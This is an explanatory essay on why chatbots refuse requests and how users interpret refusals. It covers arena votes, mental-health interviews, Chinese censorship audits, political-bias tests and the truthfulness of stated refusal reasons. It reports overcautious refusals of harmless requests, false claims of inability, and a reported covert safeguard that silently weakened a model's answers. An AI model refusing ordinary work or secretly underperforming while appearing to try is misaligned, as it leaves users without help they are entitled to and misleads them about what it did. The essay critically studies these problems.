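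These results show that people prefer a partial answer to a refusal, but they don't show whether people understand why the answer is partial. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question stated what it was withholding and that the details could enable harm. The training method rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but its description of general guidance doesn't require the model to mention that it has left something out. A user who gets only an overview could conclude that the chatbot knows nothing more, and so could the people who received vague answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

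### From votes to beliefs

A voter who rejects a refusal may resent it, think the model incapable, or simply want the other model's answer. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem to judge the user, but acknowledges that the votes don't record voters' reasons.

The simplest explanation is that people wanted an answer, and this can account for much of the pattern. Ethical refusals won 8% of all contests but only 4% against normal replies, so they must have done better when the other model also refused or hedged. The wish for an answer could also explain why technical refusals did better than ethical ones. When a chatbot refuses because it can't look up the gold price, its rival probably can't either and may offer only an invented figure, but when it declines to write a joke on ethical grounds, its rival may well write a good one.

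The results for flagged requests have more than one possible explanation. People may resent a refusal more when their request was innocent, but the other model is also more likely to answer an innocent request. The gap between the two kinds of refusal is least likely to come from a belief that the chatbot is incapable, because technical refusals admit a limit and still did better in the votes.

Asking voters for separate ratings may not reveal their reasons. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, people recruited from the general population in the UK and the US talked to two unnamed models, rated them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and chose an overall winner. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in these ratings, so most of what people recorded was one overall judgement. The researchers also had a language model explain people's choices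 and turned its explanations into features to predict votes. When they scored these features without knowing the outcome, predictions got slightly worse. A plausible explanation of why voters reject refusals could also fail to improve predictions.

Vote totals can also hide disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with two populations ranking six models. In one, 60% of voters rank the models in one order and 40% in the reverse order. In the other, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. Every head-to-head result is the same in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry scores are too. Refusals could similarly win 20% of contests because a fifth of voters always prefer them, or because every voter prefers them a fifth of the time.

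Arena's voters also choose to take part, so their behaviour may not match ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' follow-up messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were not noticeably more common before negative feedback than before other messages. People mostly complained about unsatisfactory answers. A side-by-side vote may make a refusal look worse because the user can also see the other chatbot's answer.

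In the same study, many of the requests that drew praise came from users trying to get around a model's safety limits, who praised it to encourage it to go further. Movva and colleagues found that the refusals Arena voters rejected were often correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning reply contained unsafe material. Someone trying to make a chatbot break its rules already has a good idea why it refused, so their vote is poor evidence of how a puzzled user would explain the same refusal.

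## Refusals seen as paternalism, censorship or political bias

Votes don't show why people reject a refusal, but some people have given their reasons in interviews, surveys and public disputes. Users may accuse a chatbot of paternalism (protecting them against their own wishes), censorship (hiding information from them) or political bias (favouring one side). A user who makes any of these accusations assumes that the chatbot could have answered.

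Suppose someone asks a chatbot how abortion pills work and what the usual dose is, and it replies, "I can't help with that."

| How the user reads the refusal | What the user thinks happened |
|---|---|
| Paternalism | The company doesn't trust me with a dose in case I hurt myself |
| Censorship | The company or a government wants to stop people learning about the pills |
| Political bias | The company sides with opponents of abortion |
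| Technical error | A filter for dangerous drug instructions reacted to the word "dose" |

The refusal fits every row equally well, so the user's earlier opinion of the company is likely to decide between them.

### Feeling misjudged in mental health conversations

*Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025, including 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health care. It then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

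One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt it was "infantilizing" him, because he already knew he could see a doctor. He also began to wonder what "they" would do with what he had told it. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT said it couldn't break curses. The user found such replies insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks", which is closer to a complaint about bias than about paternalism.

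Both refusals apparently happened because the software mistook a remark for a request. The users noticed the mistake but still felt judged. A third user knew that a refusal came from "the machine with safety protocols" and felt "kind of betrayed" anyway.

Gentle wording had drawbacks too. One woman preferred blunt refusals because they let her tell that she had triggered a rule, and called softer ones "camouflaged". She had used chatbots long enough to recognise the stock phrases, whereas the participants who liked vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw only a few replies each.

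The professionals mostly defended referrals to human care. They thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable for a crisis and cited the medical principle of doing no harm. But they also saw how a referral could hurt. One said that a person who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that a therapist, unlike the chatbots that refused, would first ask what the person was hoping to get.

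Some users later agreed with the professionals. One, who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, later thought it had done the right thing, though he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user avoided the national crisis line because she feared a call could bring the police to her home.

The law may also require a reply that looks like a company's paternalism. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, makes operators of companion chatbots refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A user can reasonably object to getting a hotline number, but the legislature may be responsible for it rather than the company.

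The interviews show what paternalism feels like but not how common the feeling is. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had been refused while seeking support. The researchers also described refusals to users and professionals and asked them to rate each one from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint, and the difference could easily be chance in groups this small. The described refusals came from news stories and Reddit posts, which overrepresent bad experiences, and the participants were volunteers.

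### Refusals on Chinese politics

People use "censorship" for anything a company declines to show them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as restriction that a government mandates and companies carry out. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are such a mandate. They require adherence to "core socialist values", ban content that incites subversion or separatism, and make companies pass a security assessment before they offer certain services to the public.

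Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The table shows how often each model refused when the question was in Chinese.

| Model | Where its developer is based | Refused |
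|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill can't explain the gap. Asking in English lowered refusal rates, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect, although Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

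Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals. Missing training data is the hardest alternative to exclude. Chinese censors have deleted material for decades, so a model trained on the Chinese web may have little information about a protest. The less sensitive questions can't test this explanation, because Pan and Xu checked that those topics were available on Baidu, a censored search engine. They also counted short replies containing "I don't know" as refusals. Such a reply could be true, and the chatbot could still lack the information because of censorship.

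### Refusals that change without notice

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly asks language models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Each request includes the text, so a model needs no knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek still refused 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 4.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Across all topics, the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of pages.

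Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, which looked political. GPT-5 showed no such increase. But the researchers collected at most ten pages per topic, so the increase amounted to four pages at most, and text length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals overall.

The other change came in early September, when GPT-5 began refusing two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its replies mentioned dangerous procedural details and dosages. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private citizens sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues say the two events might be connected but call this speculation, since OpenAI had announced no policy change.

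GPT-4.1 also began refusing more abortion pages. When researchers repeated requests 100 times, it refused "History of abortion" every time and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not previously refused, 75 times. Two users who each ask once for that page could therefore get opposite results and accuse each other of making things up. The refusals covered both the history of abortion and the movement against it, so they don't clearly favour either side.

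Some refusals that look like censorship probably come from a crude filter. OpenAI's moderation software flagged pages on sensitive Chinese topics more often than pages in any other category, so a user might suspect an American company of protecting Beijing. But violence was the listed reason for 81.5% of everything the software flagged. It also flagged pages about television police dramas and a passage on the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

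### Whether users notice censorship

Neither audit asked users what they believed. Users can overestimate censorship, by suspecting it when a filter has made a mistake, or underestimate it. Pan and Xu worry more about people who underestimate it, because missing information is less obvious when a chatbot apologises or gives a false answer than when a website is blocked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced one calling the island an "inalienable part of China". A user who knew nothing about either subject would have no reason to doubt these answers.

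Political restrictions can also block innocent questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would more likely attribute that refusal to a glitch than to politics.

The closest survey evidence on DeepSeek concerns its political leanings. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Americans judged DeepSeek's replies to questions about American politics to be close to neutral on average. This doesn't conflict with the audits, since the questions were not about China, but it means that a model can look impartial to people who never ask about the subjects it avoids. Researchers could measure belief in censorship directly by showing people the same refusal, labeled as DeepSeek's for half of them and as an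 American company's for the rest, and asking both groups what caused it.

### Ratings of political slant

The study Harrison describes, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, is the largest test covered here of whether ordinary people see political bias in chatbots. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 language models and showed Americans the replies in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

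For 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint of bias as partisan. People perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises unbiased output, had the second-most perceived slant, after OpenAI. The raters didn't know which company had made which model, so their opinions of the companies can't explain these results.

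However, perceived slant does not prove error or intent. Hall acknowledges that people may find a factually wrong reply neutral and a correct one slanted. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that the researchers, responding to OpenAI, said they were assessing users' perceptions, not companies' motives. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people saw less bias and trusted the replies more.

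These ratings concern answers, not refusals. A single refusal takes no position, so users can see a slant only by comparing it with how the chatbot treats the other side. GPT-4.1 refused pages on Joe Biden most often among the American political figures in Dai and colleagues' data, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so supporters of any of the three could find a refusal to object to.

### Counting lopsided refusals

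Two companies include refusals in their own tests for political bias. One is Anthropic, whose *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. Another model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether either is a refusal. The refusal rate was 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9% for Meta's Llama 4, and near zero for Grok 4.

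A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is biased. A model that refuses 5% of requests might refuse both sides equally, or refuse one side 10% of the time and the other never. Comparing responses within each pair distinguishes the two cases. On that measure, Llama 4 scored 66%, GPT-5 89%, and the other four models between 94% and 97%.

Evasive replies are hard to count. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them only sounded helpful and never did the task. A test that misses such replies will underestimate bias in a model that declines politely.

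OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists "political refusals" as one of five kinds of bias. The others are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and covering one side more fully. The company wrote roughly 500 questions, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. It found that political refusals were rare and that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias.

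That last figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. OpenAI also doesn't count a refusal as biased if its own rulebook for models justifies it, so a user who objects to the rulebook would count more refusals as biased.

Outside testers have been less favourable. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave only a right-leaning view. The newspaper classified the arguments in answers, so a model could lean left in this test and still rarely refuse.

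### The US order on "woke AI"

Suspicion of political bias has also shaped government policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that applies to language models bought by federal agencies. The models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The exception for visible judgments seems to make the order more lenient towards refusal rules that users can read than towards hidden ones.

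In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), telling agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply documents on training, risks and test scores, their usage policies, and a way for users to send feedback, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that these requirements read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than the order's title suggests. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

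The rules became milder when they were written into contracts. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its contract clause. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the next day the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which its departments can adapt.

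Supporters of the order can point to the ratings by Westwood and colleagues, in which members of both parties saw a slant. But an industry group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI called the draft contract rules vague and hard to implement, according to 商傳媒. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that governments should test for bias but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. If officials used the phrase to exclude views they disliked, the rule would give users a new reason to suspect censorship.

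The American order covers only what the government buys, while China's rules apply to services for the public. An American who gets a refusal at home can't assume the order caused it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The person who asked about abortion pills can run some of these comparisons without special access.

| What the user tries | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
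| Ask again several times in new chats | Occasional answers suggest an inconsistent filter, not a firm ban |
| Reword the question without "dose" | An answer suggests that the software misunderstood the first version |
| Ask for the usual dose of a common painkiller | Another refusal suggests general medical caution, while an answer suggests a rule about abortion |
| Ask for equally detailed help from the opposite political side | Refusals that fall mostly on one side suggest political bias |
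| Ask chatbots from companies in other countries | Refusals only from companies under one country's law suggest a legal cause |

One pair of questions is weak evidence of political bias. Even if a chatbot refused both sides equally often and at random, five refusals would all fall on the same side 1 time in 16. The two sides' requests also have to carry similar risks, since a chatbot could treat a request for drug doses differently from a request for a campaign speech for reasons unrelated to politics.

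None of these comparisons shows a company's motive. A company might ban dosage advice because it fears for users, because it fears lawsuits, or because its managers oppose abortion, and the refusals could be identical. A published rule that came into force shortly before the refusals began would be better evidence, and internal records of why the company adopted it would be better still. Technical messages can help with the narrower question of whether a refusal comes from a content filter or from missing information. DeepSeek's interface for programmers returns the error "Content Exists Risk" for some requests, which points to a filter.

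## The reasons chatbots give for refusing, and whether they are true

It takes time to make the comparisons that tell one cause of a refusal from another, so most users will look first at the reason the chatbot gives. Researchers have classified these reasons but have rarely checked whether they are true.

### Reasons in the refusals of 16 models

Li and colleagues sent each of 16 language models 200 harmful requests, 132 from a safety benchmark and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time, and a safety filter blocked the request 2% of the time. Nearly all the other replies, 77% of the total, were refusals.

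| Reason in the reply | Share of refusals | Example | Who is responsible, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." | Not stated |
| Inability | 1% | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | The model |
| The system's rules | 6% | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | An outside authority |
| Something wrong with the request | 70% | "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." | The person who asked |

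Rules and moral objections can overlap, since ethical values shape companies' rules. Li and colleagues distinguish them by whether the reply presents the limit as imposed from outside, as in "My guidelines won't allow it", or as the model's own judgement. They expect the difference to affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or just reword the request, but they studied only the replies, not users' reactions.

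The shares partly depend on how the researchers counted. When a reply gave several reasons, they counted only the one closest to the words that declined the request. "My guidelines won't allow me to help with this, and it is illegal" would count as a rule, but with the two reasons in the opposite order it could count as a moral objection. More than 6% of refusals may therefore mention a rule. GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals, and its choice of reason matched the human choice in 72 of 77 test refusals.

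Models differed widely in the reasons they gave for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The same request can therefore get a moral judgement from one chatbot and a stock refusal from another.

Claims of inability were rare at least partly because the requests were about topics such as shoplifting or fraud. Capable models usually have some information about these, so they seldom lack the knowledge to answer. On Chatbot Arena, where people asked whatever they liked, refusals that cited a technical limit were more common than ethical ones.

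### Fewer apologies, as much moralising

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Li and colleagues worry that the drop makes refusals harsher, because the newer models don't consistently soften them in other ways.

Leaving out the apology may make refusals slightly more accurate. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the words of an apology because they echo what people write, and that chatbots may not be the kind of agents that can apologise. An apology also doesn't show why a chatbot refused, since people say sorry both when they can't help and when they won't.

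Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that many chatbot refusals opened apologetically but went on to give users moral advice about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that the newest models have mostly dropped the apologetic opening and kept the advice.

Moral language can harm users in distress. In about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, the models explicitly presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Expressions of concern can also sound like accusations. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and suggested a mental health professional for anyone having thoughts of harming others, a reply that someone asking for a harmless reason, such as a crime novelist, could reasonably object to.

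### "Cannot" and "should not"

Li and colleagues classified the reasons that chatbots give in their replies. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum and colleagues tried to classify the actual reason for each refusal, inferring it from the request when the reply gave none. They collected 8,650 refusals from public collections of chatbot conversations and training examples. Their "cannot" categories cover a missing input or output channel (such as image generation), a missing skill, a faulty premise and missing information. The "should not" categories cover the law, dangerous information, privacy, offensive content, and instructions from the business that deploys the model.

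Their examples include several "should not" refusals worded as inability. One user asks for rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line and gets the reply "Sorry, I can't say that word", although a language model can produce the word. In another, a developer has told a library's chatbot not to reproduce whole books. A reader who asks for one gets "Sorry, I can't help with that" and can't tell that the developer made the rule.

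The researchers considered a category for ethical considerations but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others. Many replies appealed to ethics, mostly alongside some other reason. Moral wording, which dominates Li and colleagues' counts, was therefore a poor guide to the specific cause of a refusal.

Even trained readers often couldn't agree on why a chatbot had refused. Four people independently labelled 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. For about 10%, they together used four or more categories. The researchers had deliberately chosen a varied and unusual sample, so everyday refusals may be easier to classify. But they also attribute the disagreement to short one-sentence replies that gave no reason, so the readers had to guess it from the request. Ordinary users have to make the same guess without a list of possible causes.

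Some chatbots refuse requests that they are both unable and forbidden to fulfill. If someone asks a text-only chatbot for a gory picture, it can't produce one, and its rules might forbid it anyway. If they do, "I can't create images" is true but incomplete, and the user may take the same request to an image generator and be refused there because of the rule.

*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) covers more than unsafe requests. Li and colleagues summarise its other categories as requests that are incomplete, that the system doesn't support, that have no determinate answer, or that treat the model as human. An incomplete request needs a different response from the others because the person can supply what is missing. If someone asks a chatbot to fix a program but forgets to attach the code, the chatbot should ask for it.

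### One model with two sets of safeguards

To check whether a stated reason is true, an outsider needs to know what the system can do. Two Anthropic products make this unusually easy because they are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The previous version had the same arrangement, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "two configurations" of one model.

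Suppose a security researcher asks both Fable and Mythos to find the flaw in a program, and only Mythos does it. Fable declines. The model underlying both products has the skill, so "I don't know how to do that" would be a false explanation from Fable, while "Anthropic restricts this kind of help" would be a true one.

Fable 5's safeguards help to separate outside constraint from unwillingness. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it explained that separate AI systems, called classifiers, stop Fable from responding when they detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation* (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The refusal therefore comes from the classifiers rather than the main model's trained tendencies.

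One refusal from Fable and one success from Mythos could be chance, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. A proper test would repeat the request many times. If both products decline, the comparison does not show whether they are able to do the task. Most users have no access to Mythos, so they have to rely on Anthropic's notice.

If Opus 4.8 takes over a hard problem from Fable and replies that it can't solve it, this may be true of Opus 4.8 even if Fable could have solved it. The notice matters because a user who didn't know about the switch would conclude that Fable lacked the skill.

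A user who gets a notice may still not know whether the classifier made a mistake. Anthropic reported that its classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions but sometimes caught harmless requests. At launch, they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, so a student with an ordinary homework question could get the same notice as someone trying to make a toxin.

### False claims of inability and silent filters

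Li and colleagues' data suggest that false claims of inability are uncommon when chatbots refuse harmful requests. Only about 25 of roughly 2,500 refusals claimed inability, and some of those claims were probably true. The 25 also include statements such as "I don't have emotions or personal desires." A more common problem is the bare "I can't help with that," which is ambiguous rather than false, but which a user can easily take as a claim of inability.

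A filter can also stop a request without any reply from the model. In the 2% of cases that Li and colleagues set aside, the request produced only an error indicating a safety block. They describe this as the barest possible refusal because the message doesn't come from the model. But an error that identifies the filter can be more informative than a sentence from the model.

*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes a vaguer message. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report about Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza. It declined, citing "blocked content" without indicating who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries, which makes a general technical obstacle unlikely but leaves several other explanations open. El Touny found that the refusal fitted three of the "should not" categories: a developer's instruction, dangerous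 information and disturbing content.

Copilot gave more detail only after she asked why. Its explanation is weak evidence of the real reason, because a filter may be separate software that sends the chatbot no record of its decision. In that case, the chatbot can only give a plausible guess. This is one person's experience with one product, but anyone who asks a chatbot to explain an earlier refusal has the same difficulty.

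### A weaker answer passed off as the best available

Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards covering requests for help with developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still reply, but Anthropic would make its help less effective through methods that included changing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (adjustments to the model's internal signals that push its behaviour in a chosen direction) and retraining a small part of the model.

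A deliberately weak answer misleads people more than a refusal does, because it looks like an honest attempt. A programmer who received poor training code from Fable would conclude that the task was beyond the model, or that the code could not be improved, and might build on that code. Someone who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

Surveys of refusals would miss this behaviour too. Li and colleagues classify replies by whether they deliver what the user asked for, so they would count a complete but deliberately poor answer as compliance. *Cannot or Should Not?* leaves out replies that fail to do the task without openly declining it.

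Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of all traffic. The share must have been much higher among people who develop AI models, and any of them who got a bad answer would have had to wonder whether it was an ordinary mistake.

The policy lasted about a day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it drew objections from AI researchers, developers and policy experts, including safety experts who usually side with the company. Critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic then apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction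 entirely. Making the safeguard visible addresses the complaint that Anthropic hid the restriction, but not the complaint that it withheld help.

### What developers promise

The hidden safeguard also seemed to conflict with the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses in training. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the constitution as saying that Claude should help users "to the best of its ability" or make clear any ways in which it is failing to do so. Forethought thinks the silent weakening plausibly goes against this commitment.

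Anthropic could reply that the constitution governs how the model behaves, whereas the safeguard acted on the model from outside. A model hasn't chosen to hold back if someone has altered its signals. But the user gets the same poor answer and the same false impression whether or not the model chose to hold back. Forethought therefore argues that companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as the documents that describe its intended behaviour.

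The quoted rule requires a model to admit that its help is incomplete, but not to explain why. "I'm not going to help with this part" satisfies it whether the cause is a missing tool, a company rule or the model's own judgement.

OpenAI's description of safe completions has no rule against leaving things out of general guidance without saying so. It therefore seems to permit a safe overview that silently omits the risky steps, which Anthropic's constitution does not allow. This may be the more important gap for ordinary users, because partial answers are easier to mistake for complete ones.

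A refusal that cites company policy, such as "My guidelines don't allow this," is also hard to check if the policy is secret. When *Cannot or Should Not?* came out in late 2024, OpenAI had published a simplified example policy with four categories of content, but not the full policy it used.

### Whether to give a reason every time

The main argument for always giving a reason is that users need it to choose the right remedy. El Touny argues that Copilot should have explained that it wouldn't summarise the material because it involved graphic violence and a continuing conflict. She would then have known the reason, even if she disagreed with it.

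One objection to giving reasons is that they can insult the user, especially when they are moral. A chatbot can often avoid this by describing its own limit. It can decline the knife request by saying "I don't give instructions for injuring people", which doesn't suggest that the user is violent or ill.

Reasons can also help people get around a rule. One respondent to El Touny's small survey asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. ChatGPT declined, citing safety concerns, but answered when the user rephrased the question. The request was apparently innocent, but someone planning a cyberattack could use the same feedback. Chatbots could partly solve this by naming the kind of cause but not the exact trigger. "A safety filter stopped this request" tells an honest user that the problem wasn't a lack of skill, without revealing which words the filter reacted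 to.

A determined attacker can learn from even a minimal disclosure that the filter flagged them. A hidden safeguard avoids this, but secrecy is justified only if its benefit is large, because people flagged by mistake also get bad answers without knowing it. Secrecy is less useful against openly dangerous requests, since any refusal already shows that the company objects.

A model may not know the true reason for its refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* cites several studies in which models' confidence did not reliably predict whether they could answer. So a model can wrongly claim that it can't answer even if no company told it to hide anything. Similarly, a model that learned to refuse from examples may have learned to give a moral reason as part of the reply, so that reason may not describe what triggered the refusal.

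Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If a chatbot says it can't help because the code is missing, they can supply the code. If it says an act is wrong, they can change the situation so that the act is harmless. A continued refusal suggests that the stated reason was false or incomplete. In a 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar came close to this test. They found that models may refuse to help people evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. If a model says in all three cases that it refuses because the evasion is wrong, that can't be the real reason.

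These objections apply more to false, insulting or overly detailed reasons than to reasons in general. A wrong reason is often worse than none, because the user then tries the wrong remedy. A chatbot should therefore name the kind of cause when the system has a record of it, and admit uncertainty when it doesn't.

### Wordings that keep the causes apart

"Can't" fits every cause of a refusal, so a clear refusal needs words that fit only one cause. The table uses the earlier example of a user who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Each wording is honest only if the system has the information in the last column.

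| Cause | Wording | What the system needs to have |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I have no data on how these two medicines interact. A pharmacist can check." | A record that the search failed or that no database is connected |
| Misunderstanding | "I read this as a question about a harmful dose. Did you mean whether the two are safe together?" | Its own interpretation of the request |
| Unwillingness | "I could give you an answer, but I won't, because a wrong one could hurt you." | Evidence that it could answer and that no rule or filter stopped it |
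| Outside constraint | "The company that runs this service doesn't allow answers about drug interactions." | The text of the rule or a signal from the filter |

The misunderstanding row is the easiest to put into practice because the software only has to state how it interpreted the request, without detecting its own mistake.

Partial answers need a similar sentence, such as "I've left out the doses because a company rule doesn't allow them." If a filter has passed the request to another model, the notice could be "A less capable model wrote this answer because a safety filter flagged the topic."

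Unwillingness is the hardest cause of refusal to describe truthfully, because what looks like the chatbot's own judgement is a tendency the company trained into it. "I won't" leaves out the company's role, and "I'm not allowed to" suggests a rule that may not exist. "My training makes me decline questions like this, and I can't tell you exactly why" is clumsier but often the most accurate.
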